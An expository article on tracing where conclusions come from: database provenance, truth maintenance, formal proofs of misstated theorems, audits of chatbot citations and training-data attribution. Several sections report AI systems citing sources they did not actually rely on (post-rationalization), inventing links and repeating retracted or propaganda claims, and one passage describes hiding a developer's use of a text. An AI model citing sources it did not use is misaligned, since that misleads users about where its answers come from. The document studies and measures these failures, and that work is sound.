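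Hidden copying also makes agreement between sources look like better evidence than it is. Taking the best derivation's score ignores agreement, so the result is 0.855 whether or not the guideline is a copy. But if the pharmacist treats the scores as independent probabilities that each item is right, the calculated probability that the record and at least one of the two documents are right is 0.95 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.931. If the guideline is a copy, it adds no evidence, and the probability is 0.855. The chance that the recommendation has no sound support is then 14.5 per cent, about twice the 6.9 per cent the pharmacist calculated.

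Wang and Wu propose measuring a conclusion's fragility by the number of its derivations that survive the deletion of any single base fact. For the dose, this number is zero even if the two documents are independent, because both derivations need the patient's record. They also warn against tidying a database by deleting base facts that the others imply, because a fact with both direct evidence and a derivation can survive the loss of either. But their measure uses recorded derivations, so it would count a copied guideline as independent support.

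### Wrong rules and missing sources

An invalid rule can do more damage than a false fact, because the software may apply it to thousands of cases. Suppose the hospital's rule treats children as adults. Every child with weak kidneys then gets the wrong dose, even if the leaflet, the guideline and the record are all correct. The expression ac + bc has no symbol for the rule, so changing the values of a, b and c would not locate the fault. ORCHESTRA avoids this by recording the mappings. If the hospital did the same and labelled its rule m, the provenance would be m(ac + bc), and setting m to 0 would identify every recommendation that depended on the rule.

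Missing sources are harder to detect because they leave no trace in the record. Suppose the drug regulator halved the recommended dose last month and nobody loaded its warning. Deleting a, b or c would not reveal the omission. Database researchers call the question of why an expected answer is absent a why-not question. A why-not explanation identifies either the step that discarded the answer or the rows whose addition would have produced it. In 2017, Tannen still listed tracking such negative information as an unsolved problem, and Meliou and colleagues' method works only if somebody suggests the missing rows.

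Wang and Wu give three reasons why their system might fail to retrieve a certified fact. The search may have started from the wrong entities, the fact may lie too many steps away, or the permitted types of path may not lead to it. Engineers can test each explanation by relaxing one setting and running the search again. But all three apply only if the fact is in the collection. If the regulator's warning was never added, the hospital would have to find the gap by comparing the collection with an outside source, such as the regulator's list of warnings.

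Even loading the warning would not remove the old dose, because in Wang and Wu's basic design adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Both doses would appear in the closure until someone retracted the old one. Wang and Wu suggest an extension that would record support for and against each fact separately. It would mark a fact with support on both sides as contested, and the language model would have to show the conflict to the reader.

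### Truth maintenance

Researchers in artificial intelligence worked on retraction long before provenance polynomials existed. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that stored each conclusion with its justifications. It marked a conclusion "in" if at least one justification held, and "out" otherwise. A justification could also require that some other conclusion be out, so such a program could use the leaflet's dose as long as no safety warning was in, and drop it when someone added one. If the program derived a contradiction, it traced the justifications back to the underlying assumptions and withdrew one.

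*An Assumption-Based TMS* (Johan de Kleer, 1986) describes a program that instead labelled each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that were enough to derive it. For the dose, these sets would be {a, c} and {b, c}, which are also its minimal witnesses in the database sense. The program kept a list of assumptions that contradicted one another and removed any label that combined them. A user could then compare the consequences of different assumptions without repeating the reasoning.

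Wang and Wu describe provenance as a "truth-maintenance index" because the system can use the polynomials to identify which conclusions survive a retraction without deriving everything again.

The word "truth" in "truth maintenance system" is misleading, and Doyle later preferred "reason maintenance". These programs kept conclusions consistent with their recorded reasons, so a false assumption could remain indefinitely if it never produced a contradiction.

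### Correct proofs of the wrong theorem

Mathematics is the best place to test what a correct derivation establishes, because software can check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In the proof language Lean, a core program called the kernel checks the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician intended.

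*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct proof of a statement that differed from the intended one. The team gave its system, AlphaProof Nexus, the problem of whether two spaces of functions coincide, taken from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to that version, and the system proved that the counterexample works. The conjecture Green intended is therefore false, which rechecking the first proof could not have shown.

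In another case, the error was in the original problem. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved in Lean problem 124 from a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread from a forum for Lean users, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed it matched the website's version. Aristotle's proof was correct, but the problem was easier than Erdős intended. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao's explanation that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

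A similar doubt arose over Erdős Problem 728 in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the website's statement of the problem was vague, so when Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, it wasn't clear whether the proof settled the intended version. Mathematicians later accepted the problem as fully resolved.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean. Its maintainers have corrected 291 that didn't capture the intended meaning. Of these errors, 252 arose in translating the statements into Lean, 23 came from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 came from the source itself. One faulty definition was meant to pick out polynomials with only odd coefficients. It applied the condition to every power of x, including those above the polynomial's highest power, where the coefficient is 0. Since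 0 is even, no polynomial qualified, and any claim about "all such polynomials" would have been trivially true.

Only some mismatches lead to a false success. When the maintainers audited a sample of 100 statements, they found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Three of these were weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for proving too little. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, and four were impossible to prove as written.

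In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture that did not match the original. The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced an exact equation with a subtraction in Lean's natural numbers, where subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. As a result, the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the formal statement for every even number from 6 upwards. Six separate kernel checks accepted the proof, but in a test of 999,998 even numbers, the pair gave the wrong sum for all but one. The checks did not catch the error because they all started from the same misstated conjecture.

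The rules can also fail. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof, and could well have more. The post's larger concern is AI-written statements. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the tests that the post recommends running before relying on such code.

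A formal proof can also establish the right theorem without verifying the argument in the accompanying paper. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The statement that Lean checked was already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, and OpenAI adapted only technical details such as notation. But *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, since Lean checked a derivation of it, but that check does not assure readers that the intermediate steps in the paper are correct.

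### Narrowing the search for an error

A defender of provenance can reply that a derivation record makes errors much easier to find, even if it can't rule them out. The soundness theorem supports this, because it implies that if a conclusion is false, every one of its derivations contains a false base fact or an invalid rule. If the 5 mg dose is wrong and the rule is valid, then either the patient's record is wrong, or the leaflet and the guideline both are. The investigator has three items to check instead of the hospital's whole database.

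The trust scores can also help the investigator decide where to begin. If they are independent probabilities, the patient's record has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and the two documents have a 2 per cent chance of both being wrong, so the investigator should start with the record. But if the guideline was copied from the leaflet, one error in the leaflet would make both documents wrong, and the chance of that is 10 per cent. The investigator should then start with the leaflet. An investigator who didn't know about the copying would start in the wrong place, although with three items to check the delay would be short.

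In mathematics, once Lean has accepted a proof, a reader who wants to know whether it settles the intended problem needs to examine only the formal statement and the definitions it uses. Epoch AI, which tests AI systems on open problems, uses a program to check the proofs, while the mathematician Thomas Bloom reviewed every statement that Epoch AI had translated into Lean with automated tools. For conjectures about number sequences, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their system to prove that the formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms before it attempted the conjecture.

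Attempted proofs can expose bad statements as well. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI systems that try to prove or disprove everything in the collection, and the results mostly reveal misstatements. For two Erdős problems, AlphaProof Nexus found proofs that relied on an unintended meaning of "density". It also solved both problems after the wording was corrected. Repeated failure to prove a statement can also indicate that the statement is wrong. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of review by the AI that was trying to prove them. The AI kept restructuring its unfinished proofs until a person found counterexamples.

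All these checks use knowledge from outside the derivation, such as the known terms of a sequence or Green's account of what he meant. The record reduces how many places someone has to apply that knowledge. It helps much less when a source is missing, because nothing in the derivation leads to the regulator's warning.

The wording of the base facts also affects whom the search leads to, even when the patient received the same dose for the same reasons. If the hospital records "the correct dose is 5 mg" on the authority of the leaflet, the warning shows that a base fact is false, and the fault appears to lie with the manufacturer. If it records "the leaflet gives a dose of 5 mg", the base fact is true. The fault then lies in the hospital's rule that staff may prescribe whatever the leaflet gives without checking for newer warnings, and the hospital has to explain itself.

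## Do the sources a model cites show where its answer came from?

Wang and Wu's theorem does not cover the sentences a language model writes. When chatbots search the web, their citations are meant to show where those sentences came from. A citation resembles where-provenance, but a database records where-provenance by tracking which cells it copied, while a chatbot's citation may just be more text the model predicted.

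The chatbot's reply to the tenant linked to a page on the housing office's website. An investigator can confirm that the page exists and gives the figure of 30 days, but this doesn't show that the answer depended on the page. The model may have learned the old rule in training and then linked to a page that happened to agree. If so, the chatbot could go on answering "30 days" after the office corrects the page.

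In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that AI search engines could write fluent answers with citations that didn't support them. Wallat and colleagues, in a paper that first appeared in 2024, showed that a citation can mislead even when it supports the sentence, because the model may never have used the source. They called this post-rationalization. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) adopts their definition of a faithful citation, which requires that the cited document influenced what the model wrote.

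### Does the cited page exist?

A program can check cited links by requesting each address. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for ten systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Two of the systems were research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. When an address failed, the program looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a copy, the researchers called the link stale. If it had none, they called the link hallucinated, because the page had probably never existed.

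The share of hallucinated links ranged from 3 to 13 per cent. The highest rate came from a Google research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave about 113 links per question. OpenAI's research agent gave more stale links than hallucinated ones, which suggests it found the stale links in an out-of-date index. The hallucination rates may be somewhat too high, since the archive lacks many pages that did exist. Most of these systems are now well over a year old.

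Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing links so they could replace bad ones before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links already flagged as bad.

A working link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim, though. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,863 citations from AI agents working on biomedical research questions. Only 0.7 per cent had invented identifiers, but 15.9 per cent of the rest led to a paper that didn't support the claim.

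### Does the source support the claim?

Auditors measure how well the cited pages support an answer by splitting the answer into single claims and comparing each with the pages' text. People can do this for a few hundred claims, and larger audits use a language model whose judgments people have checked on a sample.

The largest recent audits looked at Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above the search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. Of the 98,020 claims they checked, 11.0 per cent lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed with one another on 1.4 per cent. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon,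 but according to its source the spacecraft would loop around without entering orbit.

Human reviewers agreed with the program on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. But the program couldn't read social media posts or videos, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited them. If those sources supported every such claim, the error rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result with 3,611 health questions in September 2026. They could check 12,175 statements against a cited page, and estimate that the page supported only 56.7 per cent of them, with an uncertainty range of about 45 to 69 per cent. The estimate corrects for the classifier being stricter than human coders. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child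 awake, which none of the cited pages recommended. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

Xu and colleagues had found support for 95 per cent of health claims. Part of the difference between the two audits probably comes from the questions. Agnoli and colleagues used questions written for testing medical chatbots, which averaged 44 words, while Xu and colleagues had just 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the overview. Agnoli and colleagues used the pages cited for that statement, which is closer to what a reader does when clicking the link beside a sentence.

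*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, and 31 per cent had serious problems with sourcing, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

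*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on whether their links worked, whether the linked pages were relevant and whether those pages supported the facts. When research agents searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed about the same. A reader who checked only that the links opened and looked relevant would not notice the decline.

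### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer may cite ten documents without showing which one supports which figure. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, because a log of the agent's actions doesn't make that connection. *ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a prototype that tries to make these links for companies, especially in finance.

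The software first splits each sentence into atomic claims, statements that can be true or false on their own. "The company reported revenue of $4.2 billion and net income of $0.8 billion" becomes two claims. The software then searches a store of evidence by name and keyword, keeps the few highest-ranked passages and checks whether any of them supports the claim. For figures, it also compares the value, unit and scale. A company can set rules to approve supported claims and send unsupported ones for review.

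They tested it in two settings. In the first, eight AI agents worked together to produce investment advice, and the evidence came from the data and logs of their work. In the second, a model answered general questions, and the evidence came from Wikipedia.

| | Investment advice | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting source in the top five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
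| Claims judged supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

Saxena and colleagues call the remaining 12.6 and 30.4 per cent of claims hallucinations. But the software also labels a true claim unsupported if its search misses the evidence, and in the Wikipedia test the top five results contained no supporting source in 27.3 per cent of cases. Many of the "hallucinations" in that test may therefore be failed searches. Another language model judged whether the evidence supported the claims, and nobody has yet compared its judgements with those of human reviewers, or the whole system with a rival.

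The better result for investment advice also has limits. If one agent invents a figure and a second agent repeats it in the final advice, the check can count the first agent's log as evidence. It would then show that the advice matches what the agents wrote earlier, not that either is right. The software also looks for evidence after the model has answered, so the passage it finds could support the claim without being the claim's source.

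### Did the answer depend on the source?

Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians and found no relationship between these grades and how well the citations supported the text (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews with no citations scored 40.4 per cent of the available points, against 39.2 per cent for the others. One possible reason is that the cited pages were poor or out of date. Gemini may also have answered mostly from what it learned in training, or written the answer first and looked for matching pages afterwards. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody outside Google can run the same overview without its sources.

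Someone who controls the system can. The direct test is to remove a document from the prompt, generate the answer again with everything else unchanged, and compare the two. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system around this test. It gives every retrieved document one of four verdicts, depending on whether the model cited it and whether removing it changed the reply enough to pass a threshold:

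| Verdict | Cited? | Effect of removal | Documents in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | Yes | At or above threshold | 1 |
| Hallucinated citation | Yes | Below threshold | 1 |
| Uncited influential | No | At or above threshold | 7 |
| Low influence | No | Below threshold | 1 |

The questions came from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Its creators marked which articles contain those facts. For each question, ProvenAI retrieved ten passages from a collection of 509,300, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, wrote an answer with at most two citations.

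The model answered 53.5 per cent of 7,405 questions correctly. Its citations had an F1 score of 71.6 per cent, which is the harmonic mean of the share of cited articles that were right and the share of right articles that were cited. Faizan and Alharthi conclude that good citations and correct answers are different things. But they did not use the removal test in this run, because it would have required eleven generations per question instead of one, so their evidence about influence comes from a single question.

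That question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the right two articles. Removing one of those articles had an effect below the threshold, but removing any one of seven uncited passages had an effect at or above it. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers reinforced the answer.

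The influence score is 0.8 times the change in the reply's wording plus 0.2 times the change in its citations. Each change runs from 0, for no difference, to 1, for nothing in common. The wording measure would count "Yes" and "They were both American" as completely different, even though they give the same answer. The average score in the example was 0.97, so none of the ten documents can have scored below about 0.65. Removing any of the documents, even the "hallucinated citation", must therefore have changed much of the reply's wording.

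The threshold is normally the median score for the question, so at least five of the ten documents pass it. Since the model can cite only two, at least three will count as "uncited influential" for nearly any question. The example still shows that passages missing from the citations can affect a reply's wording, but not how often they do or whether they change the conclusion.

A better test would compare the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word with and without the document. Faizan and Alharthi define influence in principle as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two such sets of probabilities differ. Their software doesn't expose the probabilities, so they compared the text instead. They prove that if the model always chooses the most likely word and gives it a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below ½, then any change in the text implies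 a divergence of at least 2(½ − ε)² at the first word that differs. But the probabilities can also change without changing the text. If removing a document lowers a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will still choose that word.

Removing one document at a time also has the same weakness as the necessity test in databases. If two passages both give the notice period, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, so neither would appear to matter. ContextCite, an earlier method, removes many random combinations of passages and uses the results to estimate each passage's effect. This requires more generations, but it can detect sources that substitute for one another.

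### Moving a citation with four words

Another test, devised by Wallat and colleagues, adds text instead of removing it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated it with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one of them. The researchers copy four words of its answer into a passage it did not cite, then ask the question again. The original source is still there, so a model that cites the passage it used should cite the same passage again.

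In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved in this way for 145 of 1,123 claims (about 13 per cent) on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved for only 2.9 per cent. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three research agents that other teams had trained from the same model. The training rewarded correct answers, so citing the wrong passage did not reduce an agent's reward. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the fourth set.

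In one version of the test, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage again in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. As a control, they ran the test without the planted words, and the model cited the passage every time. The high rate therefore reflected how the researchers chose the passages and was not evidence of post-rationalization. ProvenAI has no such control, so nobody knows how much its replies would change after a harmless edit to the prompt.

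Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the cartoon summary once it contains the four words. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the switch. Even an unchanged citation doesn't prove that the answer depended on the cited source, since the model may have been able to answer without it and merely good at finding a source that matches.

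Still, other evidence suggests that superficial features partly determine which sources models cite. *CITECHOICE* (2026) reformatted 113 documents as bulleted lists, keeping the same words in the same order. This alone raised their citation credit by 6.7 percentage points. Publishers could do the same to get more citations from AI systems without adding any information.

### Written reasoning

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can look like the derivation records that databases keep, but it is the model's own account rather than a record of how the answer was produced. It might describe comparing two sources when the answer came from training.

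In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Zhichao Xu and colleagues examined two of the research agents that Khan and Bhuyan later tested. According to Khan and Bhuyan's summary, the agents' written reasoning did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers. Software around the model can log the searches and the retrieved text, so an investigator can catch such mismatches. Logs can't show whether a sentence of the reasoning affected the answer. To test that, the investigator would have to change the sentence and regenerate the answer, much as in the removal test.

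Khan and Bhuyan (September 2026) point out that an agent may describe its search accurately and then cite the wrong passage, or reason badly and cite the right one.

### Accurate citations of false sources

A citation can pass all three tests and still lead the reader to a false claim, because the source itself can be wrong. For example, copies of scientific papers remain online after journals publicly retract them.

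Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. All the retractions were at least nine months older than the models' training data. The models still answered that the paper had not been retracted in most cases: 82 per cent for GPT OSS 120B, 84 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 88 per cent for DeepSeek R1. They often explained that the abstract didn't mention a retraction. When they identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. Gemma correctly reported that a paper on superconductivity had been retracted but gave fabricated data as the reason, whereas the journal's notice said that the paper misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing.

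Thelwall tested models without web access. A chatbot that can search could look up a paper's status if its developers made it do so. False alarms were rare among the tested models, which wrongly called a valid paper retracted in about 0.1 per cent of their usable answers.

Propaganda is harder to deal with because no journal issues a notice. In July 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, designed the questions around 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries on search pages did worse than both. Overall, the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about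 as often as search engines linked to them.

Some chatbots named the wrong source because they took false branding at face value. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine's branding. Other answers accurately cited false reports. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek cited an article on the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach the president.

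An accurate citation may also omit what the reader most needs to know about a source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of 168 answers about American elections from seven chatbots. Of these answers, 48.2 per cent cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has partisan backing, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in this problem, although anyone can repeat the count.

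### When a source is withdrawn

NPR shared its results with the companies. Google replied that it had already updated some of the answers. Microsoft's Bing stopped showing an AI summary for the questions it had failed. DuckDuckGo said that it asks users to flag bad answers and fixes them continuously. These changes affect the next person who asks. There seems to be no public evidence that any large AI search service goes back and corrects answers it has already given when a source turns out to be false or is withdrawn.

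ORCHESTRA can remove the consequences of a deleted row because it records every derivation that used the row. An AI company has no such record, but it could search its logs for answers that cited a retracted paper and notify the users who received them. That would help some people, but the company would also warn users whose answers did not depend on the paper, and it would miss answers that the paper influenced but that did not cite it.

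The company could narrow the list by removing the paper from the search index and generating each answer again. But if the model had also learned the paper's claim in training, the new answer might repeat it, because removing the paper from the index would not change the model's weights. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo 3 7B confidently repeats a scientific claim without accounting for its later correction or retraction.

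## Can an output be traced to the training data behind it?

If the housing office's chatbot did not take "30 days" from the page it cited, the figure probably came from its training data. An investigator would want to know which documents the model learned it from, a problem researchers call training-data attribution. They either search the training data for the words of the answer or estimate how the answer would differ if the developer had left a document out.

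### Why there is usually no small witness

In the travel website's database, two of the eight rows were enough to put HarborCruz on the list of agencies with boat tours. For a language model's answer, there is usually no such small part of the training data that is enough to produce it. During training, the developer's software measures the model's loss on a batch of text, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. The software then computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next batch. Because every document changes the same weights, and the model uses those weights for every answer, the lineage of "30 days" is the entire training set.

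A witness would be a set of documents that is enough for a model trained on them alone to produce the answer. A model trained only on one page about rent law couldn't write a sentence, so any witness must also contain enough text for a model to learn English. To find a minimal witness, someone would have to train a new model for each candidate set.

Deleting the documents that state a fact often doesn't stop a model from learning it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital. It got about 660 right. For each of these, they removed the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Warsaw and Poland, and many that mentioned only one of the two. A second model, trained on the remaining text, got only 261 of the 660 wrong. The filter probably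 missed some mentions, but models can also guess a fact from related facts or from which answers are common, and in those cases no particular document is the source.

### Matching the words

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of where-provenance is searching its training data for the words in its output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data. The training data for one of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words and word fragments).

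OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training data, without running past the end of a sentence. It keeps the longer stretches with rarer words, because a common phrase could have come from many sources. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula for how well a document's words match a query. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds, which is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, like the entries in a dictionary.

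In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found documents containing those words. A user could then open the original web page and judge whether to trust it. But the matches are often only loosely relevant. A language model scored the top document's relevance at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the reply or as evidence for it.

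OLMoTrace looks for matches after the output is generated, so it can miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

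A model can also produce a passage without having trained on the matching text. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, collected passages that a model could finish word for word from their first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still finish about 40 per cent of them. In most of these cases, the data still contained near-duplicates or shorter pieces of the passage, or the passage followed a pattern such as counting. When they also deleted text that shared shorter stretches with the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent.

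The researchers also exploited this gap deliberately by training a model on specially altered pieces of a passage. The model reproduced the passage, even though a standard overlap test would have found no copy of it in the training data. A developer could do the same to hide its use of a text.

### Deriving an influence score

Influence functions estimate how an output would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. The derivation starts by giving that example slightly more weight than the others.

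Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples, θ the model's weights, and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss, L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ). If one example z counts extra by a small amount ε, the best weights θ*(ε) instead minimise L(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ). The gradient, written ∇, is zero at a minimum, so

∇L(θ*(ε)) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

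dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The Hessian measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. An example with a given gradient moves the weights less in directions where the loss curves steeply.

The last step converts the change in the weights into a change in the output. Let z′ be the output in question, treated as a piece of text with its own loss. Removing z takes away its 1/n share of the average, so ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in the loss on z′ is

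Δℓ(z′) ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).

The symbol ᵀ means multiplying the two lists of numbers on either side entry by entry and adding up the products. A positive result means the output would become less likely without the example, so the example supported the output.

Suppose the housing office's model has one weight, θ, and predicts that every repair will take θ days. The four training examples are repairs that took 2, 4, 6 and 12 days. With the loss ½(θ − y)², where y is the actual number of days, the best weight is the average, θ* = 6. At that weight, the gradient for each repair is 6 − y, and H is 1. A new repair takes 10 days, so its gradient is −4 and its loss is 8.

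For the 12-day repair, the gradient is −6. The formula predicts that removing it would change the loss on the new repair by ¼ × (−4) × (−6) = +6. Retraining shows how far off this is:

| Repair removed | Estimated new weight | Weight after retraining | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 4.5 | 4 | +6 | +10 |
| 2 days | 7 | 7.33 | −4 | −4.44 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because removing a quarter of the data is a large change. With 1,000 repairs, the estimated shift in the weight would be within about 0.1 per cent of the true shift.

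### Applying the formula to a neural network

The repair model has a single best weight, and training finds it. Koh and Liang, who adapted this technique from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), acknowledged there that the theory breaks down for models without that property. A neural network's loss can have many low points and flat directions, where H has no inverse, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. The usual remedy is to adjust H until it has an inverse, but according to Sindlinger and colleagues, earlier research found that the score then no longer estimates the effect of removing an example.

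H is also far too large to compute, since a model with a billion weights would give it a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore use something simpler. Gradient similarity ignores H and compares the two gradients directly, while EK-FAC approximates H separately for each layer of the network. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights. The paper checked its estimates against a mathematical stand-in for retraining, and cautioned that the models it studied were smaller than the one behind the assistant whose answers it used.

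*TRAK* (2023) compresses the gradients to reduce the computation needed. It also used fact tracing, a test of whether a method can find the training passages that state a fact the model has just learned. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which can score all 365 million passages in the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. Scale had become less of an obstacle, but it remained unclear whether the scores were right.

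### Testing the scores by retraining

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, often 1 per cent, retrain the model and record the loss on a given output. They repeat this with many different removals. For each removal, they also predict the change in loss by adding up the influence scores of the removed examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, where 1 means the predictions rank the removals in exactly the right order and 0 means no relationship.

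Chance complicates this test. Developers start training from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that attribution should predict how a change in the training data affects the whole range of possible models. In one of the paper's small experiments, removing a particular example hardly changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that a score based only on the average would not show.

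*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the starting weights and the order of the data to study one specific model. It works backwards through the saved training steps, calculating how each example affected the weights at every step and how those changes carried through to the output. Ilyas and Engstrom used it on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, after fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data). When they removed 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data, the method's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

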